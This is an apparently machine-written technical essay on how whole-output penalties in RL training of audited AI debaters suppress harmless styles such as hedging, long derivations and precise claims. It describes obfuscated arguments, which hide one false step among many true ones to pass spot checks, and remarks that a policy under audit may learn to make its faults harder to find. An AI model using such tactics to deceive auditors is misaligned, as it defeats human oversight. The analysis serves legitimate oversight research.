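# How penalties on whole outputs suppress styles of argument

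## Penalizing a whole argument for one false step

Developers often train a language model by having it write a complete answer, giving that answer a single score, and adjusting the model to make similar answers more or less likely. When one false sentence lowers the score, the adjustment also penalizes the true sentences, the wording, the length and the level of detail. Collateral suppression occurs when the model drops a harmless writing habit because of penalties meant for something else. These habits are mostly argument styles, meaning features of how someone makes a case that don't settle whether the case is true. Examples include long derivations and frequent hedges (wording that signals uncertainty about a claim the speaker still makes).

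Suppose an AI debater has to argue that a planned footbridge can carry a certain crowd, and it gives a technical argument in ten steps. The first six calculate the load and include two hedges: the crowd estimate is "probably on the high side", and the wind figure comes from a weather station some distance away. Step seven gives the wrong yield strength for the steel. Steps eight to ten do correct arithmetic on the numbers from earlier steps. An auditor later finds the falsehood, and the developer penalizes the whole transcript. The penalty applies equally to the error, the nine steps that were fine, and the hedges, which a careful engineer would want to see.

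### Debate, and flaws that nobody can point to

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate as a way to supervise systems whose work is too complicated for a person to check directly. Two models argue about whether an answer is correct, and a weaker judge picks the winner. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes the hope that each debater can keep focusing more narrowly on flaws in the other's case until the remaining dispute is simple enough for a human to judge.

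Researchers now train models this way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one Gemini model play both a generator, which solves a mathematics problem, and a critic, which attacks the solution. A smaller model, which is not trained, votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The generator's reward is the share of votes it wins, and the critic gets the rest. In the version with a rebuttal, the generator's solution and rebuttal receive the same reward, so if it wins six of the eight votes, both receive 0.75. This set-up has no audits, but one verdict already determines the reward for everything the generator wrote.

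The main theoretical obstacle for debate is the obfuscated argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) defines it as an argument that both debaters know is flawed, but whose flaw neither has enough computation to find. Barnes and Christiano ran into the problem while testing debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions (*Debate update*). In their simplest illustration, a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, has no prime factors below some number X and none above X, and so has none at all. The honest debater can show by a standard test that the number is composite, so at least one of the two claims must be false. But a debater who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number, and nobody knows how to do that in reasonable time.

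A general way to defend a false conclusion is to choose a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then assert both A and "A implies the conclusion". Exactly one of these is false, and the debater doesn't need to know which. Splitting each of them again in the same way gives four assertions, one of them false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 assertions, and still only one is false. A judge who checks a few at random will almost certainly find them all correct.

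Honest arguments can also be long and need every step to hold, as Barnes and Christiano noted when they considered whether a judge could distrust such arguments. When they began to write out honest arguments for the same physics questions, two of the trees already had around 30 nodes each with less than half of the tree expanded, and an error at any one of many nodes could have defeated the whole argument. Length and complexity are therefore poor evidence of dishonesty in the cases where debate is most needed. This matters for collateral suppression because a training method that makes long arguments rarer will make some true ones rarer.

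### Rare audits with heavy penalties

Spot checks do work on some arguments. Li and colleagues give the example of a debater who says that two-thirds of published papers support a claim, where the claim counts as true if most of them do. If the claim is false, the debater must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, all of them among the two-thirds said to support it. Checking one of those at random therefore exposes the lie at least a quarter of the time, and ten independent checks expose it about 94% of the time. If the debater instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one false entry is enough to overturn the majority, and a random check may have only a one-in-fifty chance of finding it. The footbridge argument is similarly fragile, since a single wrong number can undo it.

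Recent protocols therefore limit which arguments debaters may use. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) showed that an honest debater can win without much more computation than the opponent if the argument is stable, meaning roughly that small errors in its parts don't overturn it. In the newer protocol of Li and colleagues, a debater loses outright for breaking a claim into parts that are too fragile in this sense. This rule excludes fragile arguments even when every step is true, though the exclusion is explicit and intended. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box to query can do substantially better on this class of problems. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small enough or robust enough to verify in this way.

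Another option is to allow the long arguments, check a few transcripts thoroughly, and make the penalty for a falsehood large. This is the economics of crime. Gary Becker argued in 1968 that an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of detection times the punishment, which means that an authority can save money by catching fewer people and punishing them harder. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply this logic to a model that answers questions (the solver) and a second model that decides which answers to audit. Good behaviour pays for the solver when

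p × (r_A − r_M) > Ω,

where p is the chance of an audit, r_A the reward for passing, r_M the reward (usually negative) after failing, and Ω the extra gain from misbehaving. If Ω is 1 and the auditor checks one answer in 50, the gap between passing and failing has to exceed 50. Check one in 100 and it has to exceed 100.

In the equations of Agarwal and colleagues, a larger penalty does not change the rate of good behaviour when the auditor is also a model in training and loses reward for every check. At the point where the two models' incentives balance, that rate depends only on the auditor's own rewards, and the larger penalty lowers the audit rate instead. A developer can avoid this by fixing the audit rate in advance.

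In their scheme, an audit sends a solver's answer to a more resource-intensive procedure, which might itself be a debate. Auditing the debate transcripts applies the same idea one stage later. This could deter obfuscated arguments, because a debater making one can't say where the flaw is but may well have the information that its conclusion is wrong, which is all that deterrence needs. But the audit may not tell the training process which step was wrong. An auditor who works through every step will know that the steel was at fault, while one who waits to see whether the bridge holds will know only that something was. Even the first auditor's finding is lost if the training method accepts only one number per transcript.

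### How one number changes a model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, using a rule called the policy, which training changes. The reward is the score an output receives, and the advantage is how much better or worse that score was than expected. A positive advantage makes the output's tokens more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

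Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, calculates the expected reward by averaging the rewards of a group of outputs to the same prompt. Suppose the policy writes eight transcripts about the footbridge, and six pass an audit and get a reward of 1 while two fail and get 0. The average is 0.75, so each passing transcript is 0.25 above average and each failing one is 0.75 below. GRPO then usually divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, which changes their sizes but not their signs. Every token in a failing transcript gets the same negative advantage, including the tokens in the wrong yield strength and those in the remark about the weather station.

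Zhang (2026) surveys 69 papers on this problem in *From Reasoning to Agentic* and calls the uniform treatment a crude approximation that still works for shorter outputs. The approximation gets worse as outputs get longer. A model's reasoning on one problem can run from about 500 tokens to more than 30,000, and in one software-engineering set-up the average attempt took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. In that set-up, when a move in turn three is wrong, dozens of correct moves after it get the same penalty.

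Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of outputs to the same prompt, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better output relative to the other. Audited debates could supply such pairs, each with one transcript that passed and one that failed. But DPO still compares whole outputs, so if the failing transcript also happened to hedge more, that pair alone does not show that the hedging was unrelated to the failure.

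Credit assignment means working out which parts of an output deserve the reward or the blame. Zhang makes this exact by returning to the state just before some part of the output, putting a substitute in its place, letting everything afterwards run under the same rules, and comparing the expected rewards. The footbridge transcript should pass if the wrong yield strength is replaced with the right one, but it still fails if a hedge is replaced with a flat assertion. The wrong yield strength is therefore to blame, and any blame assigned to the hedge is misattribution.

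### What the policy might learn from the penalty

Agarwal and colleagues say a model has an "incentive" toward a behaviour when the training signal raises the probability of that behaviour, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. That definition is enough for everything that follows.

The developer wants the policy to stop giving wrong figures for steel, and to stop asserting falsehoods in general, without otherwise changing how it argues. Training on enough varied transcripts may achieve this. If hedges appear equally often in transcripts that pass and transcripts that fail, training reinforces them in the passing transcripts and penalizes them in the failing ones, and the two effects tend to cancel.

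But hedges and errors are probably correlated. A model that hedges when it is unsure will hedge more where it is more often wrong. Long derivations may also be correlated with errors, because they tend to come with hard questions. If so, failing transcripts contain more of these styles than passing ones, and a penalty on the whole output can teach the policy to avoid these styles even in arguments that are entirely true.

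The policy might also say less. Five steps offer fewer places for an error than ten, and "the steel is strong enough" is harder to prove wrong than a figure. This incentive remains even when blame is assigned correctly. If the auditor penalizes only step seven (a located penalty), the hedges are safe, but each further claim still carries some risk of a penalty. At the extreme, the policy stops answering. Agarwal and colleagues mention that when they trained their solver without the auditor, it collapsed into abstaining almost every time.

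A policy under audit might also learn to make its faults harder to find.

Misattribution and the incentive to say less can produce the same shorter, less detailed transcript. Better credit assignment should remove misattribution, but the incentive to say less remains until the developer changes the rewards, for example by giving some credit for correct detail.

### Measuring collateral suppression

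A style can become rarer because the penalty removed false arguments, as intended, so a drop in its frequency isn't enough to show that the penalty suppressed it in true ones. For example, a set might contain 100 true arguments, 60 of them with hedges, and 100 false ones, 80 of them with hedges, so that 70% of all the arguments contain hedges. Training then removes 80 of the false arguments and changes nothing else. If 16 of the remaining 20 contain hedges, the same rate as before, the overall share falls to about 63%, though the true arguments haven't changed.

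Collateral suppression is a drop in how often a style appears *among true arguments*. In the example, the number of hedged arguments per 100 true ones might fall from 60 to 30. A fair measurement also has to compare arguments on the same questions. If a model stops attempting hard questions, its remaining true arguments will be shorter on average because easy questions need less argument. Losing the answers to hard questions is a separate harm. For hedges, the measurement also has to consider whether they are still warranted, since a model that has become more reliable about steel has less reason to hedge about it. Because training can change length and tone for unrelated reasons, the drop has to be larger than in a comparison model that went through similar training without the penalty. A second comparison model, trained with located penalties that target the false step, helps separate the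 causes. If part of the drop disappears in that model, misattribution probably caused that part.

Few studies measure all of this at once. Theory can show which way a penalty pushes and under what conditions, but not how far a real model will move. Controlled training experiments can measure the size of the effect because researchers change only the penalty. Tests of released models show the behavior ordinary users encounter, but they usually don't show which part of the training caused it.

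Most of this evidence comes from outside debate, chiefly from work on factual accuracy, mathematical reasoning and the refusal of harmful requests. The mechanics of the update carry over, since GRPO treats a debate transcript like any other string of tokens. The other pressures on the model may differ, because a debater must also persuade a judge, whose preferences can affect how it argues. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, before they set word limits, the critic's output grew substantially longer because the judge favoured verbose critiques. A penalty on long arguments would have the opposite effect.

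## Theory: how a penalty on the whole output reaches its harmless parts

### One advantage for every token

A developer who trains a policy with rewards wants to raise the expected reward J, which is the average reward over everything the policy might write after a given prompt. Call an output y, its probability π(y) and its reward R(y). J is then the sum of π(y) × R(y) over all possible outputs. The training method needs the gradient of J, written ∇J, which is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises J fastest. That sum has far too many terms to calculate. But ∇π(y) equals π(y) × ∇log π(y), which turns the gradient into an average over the policy's own outputs, and a few samples are enough to estimate an average:

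∇J = E[R(y) × ∇log π(y)].

The policy writes one token at a time, so π(y) is a product of token probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum. Let g_t be the gradient of the log-probability of token number t, given everything before it. Each g_t is the direction that makes that token more likely in that place. Replacing the reward with the advantage A, the reward minus its expected value, gives

∇J = E[A × (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_T)].

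The subtraction leaves the average unchanged. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so raising one lowers others, and the average of g_t over the tokens the policy might write at that point is exactly zero. Multiplying g_t by a constant leaves that average at zero.

The same A multiplies every g_t. In *BALTO*, a paper on false statements in answers that should rest on supplied documents, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) split the sum into wrong tokens and correct factual tokens. They point out that a negative A pushes down the probability of both. In their pilot on financial questions, only 2.77% of the tokens in an answer were wrong on average. They argue that the "spurious penalty" on the rest can dominate the update and make answers less informative.

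A model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the footbridge policy had a 60% chance of writing "probably" at one position, wrote it, and produced a transcript with an advantage of −0.75. If the scores could move independently, a training step of size 1 would lower the score of "probably" by 0.75 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.3. If the wrong yield strength had a 30% chance, its score would fall by 0.75 × (1 − 0.3), or about 0.53, which is a larger drop only because the policy was less likely to write it.

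### Why the pushes can cancel

Now suppose 60% of the transcripts hedge about the wind figure, 40% state it flatly, and both kinds pass three times in four. A hedged transcript has an advantage of +0.25 when it passes and −0.75 when it fails, so its average advantage is 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0. More generally, the average push on the score of a token v at a given point in the text is proportional to

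π(v) × (Q(v) − V).

Q(v) is the expected reward if the policy writes token v and then continues as usual, and V is the expected reward before it chooses that token. On average, training pushes v down only if Q(v) is less than V.

This holds even for the correct arithmetic after the error. Once the wrong yield strength is in the transcript, a thorough audit will fail the transcript whatever step eight contains. Q(v) therefore equals V for every way of writing step eight, so the average push on each version is zero.

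But a sampled transcript contains only one version of step eight, and the update pushes that version down. To cancel that push in the same update, the training method would have to sample many continuations of the same flawed beginning. GRPO instead starts eight transcripts from the prompt, and probably no two of them share the same text after a sentence or two. The cancellation therefore has to come from other transcripts, in other batches, with similar but not identical wording.

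So correct content is penalized in individual outputs, but often not on average. Li and colleagues use the zero average of g_t in their proofs for BALTO. They also note that the average need not be zero among outputs with a particular reward and pattern of errors. Failing outputs can contain more of some style than the policy writes in general, in which case passing outputs must contain less of it.

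Practical methods also don't follow ∇J exactly. GRPO limits the credit for moving a token's probability far from its old value, and in its common form it divides by the length of the output. Exact cancellation therefore isn't guaranteed, even with unlimited samples.

### When long outputs fail more often

Suppose half of a policy's outputs to one prompt are long, and half are short. 30% of the long outputs contain a falsehood, and so do 10% of the short ones. An auditor checks every output and deducts 1 if it contains a falsehood, so the expected reward is −0.2.

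| Output | Share of all outputs | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long, sound | 35% | 0 | +0.2 |
| Long, with a falsehood | 15% | −1 | −0.8 |
| Short, sound | 45% | 0 | +0.2 |
| Short, with a falsehood | 5% | −1 | −0.8 |

The average advantage of a long output is 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.8 = −0.1, and that of a short one is +0.1. Training therefore makes long outputs rarer, even though 70% of them are sound and every sound one got a positive advantage. If the policy chooses between a long and a short output at one early point, a first step of size 1 lowers the share of long outputs from 50% to 47.5%. Later steps keep lowering it while long outputs still fail more often than short ones.

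This push is correct given the rewards, because replacing a long opening with a short one would raise the expected reward by 0.2, given how the policy currently finishes its long outputs. Long outputs may fail more often simply because they contain more claims, in which case the policy has a real incentive to say less. Or they may fail because of one bad habit, such as quoting yield strengths from memory, which the policy could drop and still write at length.

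In the second case, training changes the habit and the length at the same time. In a minimal model, one adjustable choice sets whether an output is long or short, and another sets whether a long output gives a right or a wrong figure. The failure rate of short outputs stays at 10%. When training takes many small steps, the share of long outputs drops from 50% to about 41% by the time their failure rate has also fallen to 10%. If the two rates fall together from then on, length no longer affects the expected reward, so the share of long outputs stays at about 41% and doesn't recover.

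The same percentages can also arise when the average push on length is zero. Suppose the policy answers a hard question and an easy one equally often. It includes a falsehood in 40% of its answers to the hard question, whatever their length, and in none of its answers to the easy one. Three-quarters of its answers to the hard question are long, as are one-quarter of its answers to the easy one. Over both questions, 30% of long outputs and 10% of short ones contain a falsehood. But on each question separately, long answers do as well as short ones, so Q(v) equals V and the average push is zero.

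Penalties don't suppress long derivations just because they are more common on hard questions, or hedging just because it is more common when the model is unsure. GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, so in this example the long and short answers would have equal average advantages. Penalties can still suppress long answers if some part of the training pools the questions. For example, a developer might train a second model to predict audit results and use its predictions as the reward. That model could learn that length predicts failure, and would then give long answers lower rewards even on the easy question.

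Shared parameters are another route. The calculations so far let the policy adjust its scores separately at each point in the text, but a real model uses the same parameters everywhere. A step of size η on an output y changes the log-probability of another output z by roughly

η × A × (∇log π(y) · ∇log π(z)).

When the two outputs depend on the parameters in similar ways, the dot product is positive and a penalty on y also lowers z. If most wrong figures occur in hedged passages, correctly penalizing a wrong figure may also reduce hedging in places where every figure is right. More samples don't fix this, because the penalty on the wrong figure isn't random noise that averages out.

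### Rare audits and accidental styles

An auditor who can't check every output might check one in 100 and deduct 100 for a falsehood. If 20% of outputs contain falsehoods, the deduction applies to 0.2% of outputs, and the expected reward is still −0.2, the same as if the auditor checked everything and deducted 1. But the variance rises about 125-fold, from 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to 0.002 × 100² − 0.2² = 19.96.

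In a batch of 1,000 outputs, the second auditor checks about ten and catches about two. Suppose half of the outputs hedge, and hedging is unrelated to falsehood. In a quarter of such batches, both of the caught outputs will hedge. The hedged outputs then have an average reward of −0.4 and the others 0, which gives hedging an average advantage of −0.2. This is twice the push on length in the example above, and it arises only by chance. In another quarter of the batches, neither caught output hedges, and hedging gets the same push upward. If the auditor had checked every output, it would have caught about 200, of which roughly 100 would be hedged, give or take six or seven. The accidental advantage would then usually be around 0.01.

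Over many batches, the chance effects average out to zero. But the policy's habits may not return to where they started, because each batch changes the policy and the next batch starts from the changed version. A habit that has become rare is also slow to recover, since the average push on a token is proportional to its current probability. Smaller steps and larger batches reduce the drift but make training slower or more expensive.

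The noise comes mainly from the small number of audits rather than the size of the penalty. If the developer used only the ten audited outputs, with a penalty of 1, the standard error of the average reward would be about 0.13. Using all 1,000 outputs with a penalty of 100 gives 0.14, because the ten audits provide about as much information in both cases.

GRPO divides each output's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If audit results are the only reward and one output in a group of K fails, that output gets a normalized advantage of −√(K − 1). For K = 8 that is about −2.65, and each of the other seven gets about +0.38. Multiplying the penalty by 100 to make up for rare audits has no effect on the update, because the standard deviation also becomes 100 times larger. If the reward also includes a judge's verdict, a large penalty makes the verdict's effect within that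 group very small. With a penalty of 100 on one output in a group of eight, the standard deviation is about 33, so a difference of 0.25 in the judge's reward between two of the other outputs shrinks to less than 0.01.

One of the BALTO paper's two theorems concerns this division. If a share p of outputs is sound, a failing output has a normalized advantage of −√(p/(1 − p)). That is −2.65 when 87.5% are sound, about −10 at 99% and about −32 at 99.9%, and its magnitude grows without limit as failures become rarer. Li and colleagues conclude that one rare mistake late in training can cause a huge negative update on a whole output and destabilize what the model has already learned.

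The penalty on an individual failure grows as failures become rarer, but only up to a point. In a group of eight, it can't go beyond −2.65, and a group with no failures produces no update if passing or failing is the only reward. In the same derivation, the *average* update is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which shrinks toward zero as failures disappear. For an argument style that happens to be in the failing output, the individual penalty still matters most, and it applies to every token.

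The other theorem compares the noise in this kind of update with the noise in BALTO's own. BALTO gives each wrong token an advantage of −1 and shares an equal positive amount among the correct factual tokens, so that an output with 4 wrong tokens and 80 correct ones gives each of the 80 an advantage of +0.05. All other tokens get zero. Let T be the number of tokens, N the number of wrong ones, and σ² the variance of the gradient of a single token. Li and colleagues assume that the gradients of all tokens vary in the same way and that, averaged over pairs of tokens, they are not negatively correlated. They then prove that

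- the variance of the whole-output update is at least T × σ²;
- the variance of BALTO's update is at most 4 × E[N²] × σ².

BALTO's update is therefore less noisy whenever 4 × E[N²] is smaller than T. If the number of wrong tokens is fixed, this condition holds when that number is less than half the square root of T. A transcript of 10,000 tokens can have up to 49, which is more than enough to cover one wrong yield strength. But a small *share* of wrong tokens is not enough, as the paper acknowledges. If every answer had the pilot's 2.77% share, the guarantee would hold only up to about 325 tokens. BALTO may still be less noisy for longer answers, but the theorem doesn't show it.

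The theorem also leaves out part of the noise that rare audits create. It covers the variation among outputs with the same reward and the same pattern of errors, but not how the average update varies from one such pattern to another. The bound on the whole-output update does include the average squared advantage, which normalization sets to 1. Without normalization, that factor is the variance of the reward, so rare auditing in the example above would raise the bound from 0.16 × T × σ² to about 20 × T × σ².

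### Fixed pairs and the outputs around them

DPO doesn't have the same cancelling property when it trains on a fixed set of pairs. For a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻, its update is

w × (∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻)),

where w is a positive weight that shrinks as the policy learns to separate the two. The tokens of y⁺ go up and those of y⁻ go down, apart from the effects of shared parameters. Where both transcripts begin with the same words, the terms cancel exactly. After the first difference, every token in the rejected transcript gets a push downward.

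Under the policy gradient, the pushes on a harmless hedge cancel on average because the outputs are fresh samples from the policy itself, so the hedge appears in passing and failing transcripts in the proportions needed to cancel them. With a fixed set of pairs, the pushes aren't guaranteed to cancel. Training reuses the same rejected transcript on every pass through the data, even if the current policy would hardly ever write it. The pushes will roughly offset each other if the preferred transcripts contain as many hedges as the rejected ones, in similar places. In a small set, the hedges may well be unevenly distributed, and training repeats the imbalance on every pass.

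DPO also rewards only the gap between the two outputs, and the gap can widen while both become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the preferred output's probability likelihood displacement. It occurred even when they trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained.

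In their geometric explanation, a model represents the text so far as a list of numbers and scores each possible next token by how well the token's own list lines up with it. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves this representation in the direction of the list for "No" minus the list for "Never".

In an invented example with two numbers per word, "No" is (−1, 1), "Never" is (−2, 1) and "Yes" is (2, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 0), so a step of size 1 in that direction changes the score of "No" by −1, that of "Never" by −2 and that of "Yes" by +2. The step widens the gap between "No" and "Never" as intended, but "Yes" gains the most. This happens because the subtraction cancels the second number, which "No" and "Never" share, and leaves a direction that points away from both words.

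For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's internal representations of the two outputs. The more similar the outputs, the more probability the preferred one tends to lose. Their analysis makes the simplifying assumption that training can adjust each representation freely, but the score did identify the training examples that contributed most to displacement. In a larger experiment, they used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar outputs prevented the fall.

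For audited debates, this creates a trade-off. The pair that best isolates a false step is a failing transcript and a copy with only the yield strength corrected. The two transcripts are nearly identical, so training on them hardly penalizes the hedges. But they are probably also very similar by Razin and colleagues' measure, so training could make both less likely, including the corrected one. Pairs that differ more reduce that danger but bring back accidental differences in style.

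### Whether whole-output scores contain enough information

The mechanisms so far concern how particular training methods use a score, so a method that uses the same scores better might avoid some of the damage. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that one score per output can be nearly as informative as a score for every step, if the data cover the alternatives.

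The method looks for step rewards whose totals match the observed scores. Suppose transcripts with the right figure score 0, those with the wrong figure score −1, and both kinds occur with and without a hedge. The only step rewards that fit put −1 on the wrong figure and 0 on the hedge. But if every hedged transcript has the wrong figure and every unhedged one has the right figure, step rewards that put the whole −1 on the hedge, or split it evenly between the hedge and the wrong figure, fit equally well.

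The theorem gives the error when someone uses the fitted rewards to predict how well a new policy will do. Up to a constant, this error is at most

H^(3/2) × √(C × L / n).

H is the number of steps, n is the number of scored outputs, and L is a logarithmic term that grows with the number of candidate reward models and the confidence required. C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio of how often the new policy takes a given step in a given situation to how often the policy that produced the data did. If the new policy gives the right figure after a hedge in half of its transcripts and the data contain this in 5% of transcripts, C is at least 10. If the data never contain it, C is infinite and the bound is useless.

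The other assumptions are that the score is a sum of step rewards, that the candidate reward models include the true one, and that the data come from a fixed policy. An audit that fails a transcript for its first falsehood and ignores later ones can satisfy the first assumption, provided that the "situation" at each step includes whether a falsehood has already occurred. The text so far contains that information.

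But coverage is very hard to achieve when the situation is the whole text. Jia and colleagues note that for models writing token by token, covering every step essentially means covering every complete output. Suppose a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make a certain choice at each of ten steps. If those choices don't depend on the earlier text and the situation doesn't record it, C is 2. If the situation is the whole text, C is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In practice a model can generalize from one hedge to another without seeing every transcript. The theorem doesn't account for this generalization, which is also how a penalty spreads to similar outputs.

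*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to policies that collect new data as they train. Under a similar coverage condition, whole-output scores again do almost as well as step scores. Chen and colleagues also construct two-step problems in which a method with step scores needs a number of attempts that grows with the square of the problem's dimension, while any method with only total scores needs exponentially many. They also show that fitting the step rewards first and then training on them separately can trap a policy in a region where its new outputs never reveal that the fitted rewards are wrong.

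Some records can't settle the question, however large they are. Zhang describes a case in which a hidden coin determines what the model does and the reward it receives is always 1. The record would be the same whether the action raises the expected reward by a half or lowers it by a half, because it doesn't include what the other action would have earned with the same coin. A transcript has this problem if something outside the text affects both how the debater writes and whether it passes, such as a result the debater saw but the record left out.

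An auditor who picks transcripts at random doesn't change their mix of styles, so C stays the same, but n falls. With one audit per 100 transcripts, the bound on the error is ten times as large. If the auditor checks ten transcripts out of 1,000, a combination that occurs in 2% of them has an 82% chance of being missed. An auditor who picks suspicious-looking transcripts also changes the mix, and may leave some styles with no scores. Training can reduce coverage further. Once the policy has stopped writing long, hedged arguments, new audits contain none, so nobody can learn from the new scores that they would have passed.

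## Theory: why saying less pays even when blame is placed correctly

### The price of an extra step

A learner with the exact expected reward of every choice would never assign blame to a sound step or a harmless hedge, but it would still shorten many arguments.

If each step is false with probability e, independently of the others, then all n steps of an argument are true with probability (1 − e)^n. The argument contains a falsehood with probability

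1 − (1 − e)^n.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the same formula for chains of reasoning. At e = 2%, a 5-step argument contains a falsehood 9.6% of the time, and a 40-step argument contains one 55.4% of the time.

If an auditor also checks one transcript in 100 and deducts 100 if it contains any falsehood, the expected penalty is 0.096 for the short argument and 0.554 for the long one. The difference is 0.458, so a perfect learner drops the long argument unless it gains more than that in the debate.

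In general, let p be the chance of an audit, P the penalty, and G(n) the expected reward from the debate itself with an argument of n steps. A long argument of n_L steps is worth making instead of a short one of n_S steps when

G(n_L) − G(n_S) > p × P × [(1 − e)^n_S − (1 − e)^n_L].

If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the 40-step argument has to raise the chance of winning by more than 45.8 percentage points. A debater who wins 60% of the time with five steps can't gain that much, even by winning every time with 40. Halving the penalty halves the requirement to 22.9 points.

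Under a whole-output penalty, each further step adds less to the expected penalty than the one before, because a transcript can fail only once. The first step of an argument adds 0.02 and the fortieth about 0.009. In one experiment in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote biographies with about 60 facts after the first sentence, roughly 9% of them wrong. If those errors were independent, 99.7% of such biographies would contain at least one. Cutting ten facts would lower that only to 99.2%. A policy that writes at such length would therefore have to become very brief to lower its expected penalty much.

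### Charging only for the false steps

If the auditor instead deducts 100 for each false step and nothing for the rest of the transcript, the expected penalty is 0.02 per step, however many steps there are.

| Steps | Expected penalty, whole output | Expected penalty, each false step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.096 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.183 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 0.332 | 0.4 |
| 40 | 0.554 | 0.8 |

The gap between 5 and 40 steps grows from 0.458 to 0.7 because a second or third error now adds to the penalty. Penalizing each error where it occurs therefore penalizes length more than penalizing the whole output does.

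The decision to open one more step deserves this blame. Zhang's substitution test also puts the blame at 0.02, because the policy's expected reward would rise by that much if it ended the argument instead. A cruder method might lower only the probability of the wrong figure, without blaming the decision to quote one. That would weaken the push toward brevity but not remove it, since making the wrong figure less likely makes every alternative at that point more likely, including a vague phrase or a full stop. In the BALTO paper, Li and colleagues expect penalties alone to make answers shorter or less informative, and one of their experiments removes the credit for true tokens.

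Training preserves long arguments only if it rewards true steps. If the expected penalty for a false step is 1 and the expected reward for a true one is c, adding a step that is false with probability e raises the total expected reward when c × (1 − e) is greater than e. At e = 2%, c has to exceed about 0.0204, or roughly 2 points for each true step in an audited transcript if each false one loses 100. When one factual token in 50 is wrong, BALTO's rule gives each of the other 49 a credit of 1/49, which is this break-even value. A larger fixed credit encourages riskier claims. With c = 0.1, the policy gains by including any claim that is less than 9.1% likely to be false.

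Paying for true claims creates a different problem, which is padding. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, point out that a model can state one correct fact much more easily than 50 without an error, though both answers are 100% accurate. Their reward therefore adds a bonus for detail to a measure of accuracy:

F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F),

where T is the number of claims, F the number that a checker finds support for, and λ the weight on detail. In an early run, their model answered the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" by calling him an immigration attorney and then listing a large number of true facts about immigration law. They added a third term for relevance, in which a language model compares the answer with one from a reference model.

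The bonus makes less certain claims worth including. For an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, the accuracy term alone rewards a further claim only if it is more than 73% likely to be supported. Setting λ to 0.1 lowers that threshold to about 65%. With the relevance term in place, supported claims rose from 32.8 to 44.2 per answer and unsupported ones from 12.8 to 17.0 when λ went from 0.01 to 0.1.

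In one of their results, training on the accuracy term alone raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0, although the simple account predicts a fall. The 1 in the denominator may be part of the reason. It gives a single true claim a score of only 0.5 and 50 true claims a score of 0.98, so the formula already rewards length to some extent.

### Vague claims and technical detail

The policy can also reduce its risk by making a step less precise instead of dropping it. If the yield strength of the footbridge's steel is 355 megapascals, it is also between 300 and 400, so the range is true at least as often as the exact figure. An auditor may also find a loose claim harder to disprove. Suppose the debater's exact figures are wrong 4% of the time and the auditor catches 90% of those errors, while "strong enough" is wrong 1% of the time and the auditor catches half of those errors.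 With the same audit rate and penalty as before, the expected penalty is 0.036 for the exact figure and 0.005 for the loose phrase. Technical detail therefore raises the expected penalty in two ways, by adding claims and by making each of them precise.

Yona (2024) found in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* that language models tend to give specific answers that are often wrong. Sampling several answers and returning the most specific answer consistent with them raised accuracy by nearly 20 points on average when coarser correct answers also counted. The model had learned nothing new, but an auditor who counts only falsehoods would still see a large improvement.

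A score that also rewards precision can justify the risk of making an exact claim. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) gives −1 for an error, 0 for no answer, and up to 1 for a correct answer, with more precise answers scoring higher. On its scale for dates, a correct day earns 1, a correct year about 0.54 and a correct decade about 0.36. A model that is 95% sure of someone's birth year can expect about 0.46 from stating the year, so it should give the full date only if it is more than 73% sure of the date. If correct answers earned nothing, giving the year would always be at least as good as giving the date, and giving no answer would be at least as good as either.

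### What changes when the assumptions fail

Errors are not independent, and papers disagree about which way this moves the result. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) note in *The Deterministic Horizon* that the chance of an error-free chain depends only on the error rate after a correct history. If that rate is 2%, the 55.4% figure holds whatever happens after the first mistake. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) claims that if one error makes the next step harder, the chance of a fully correct sequence can only fall, but by then the sequence already contains an error.

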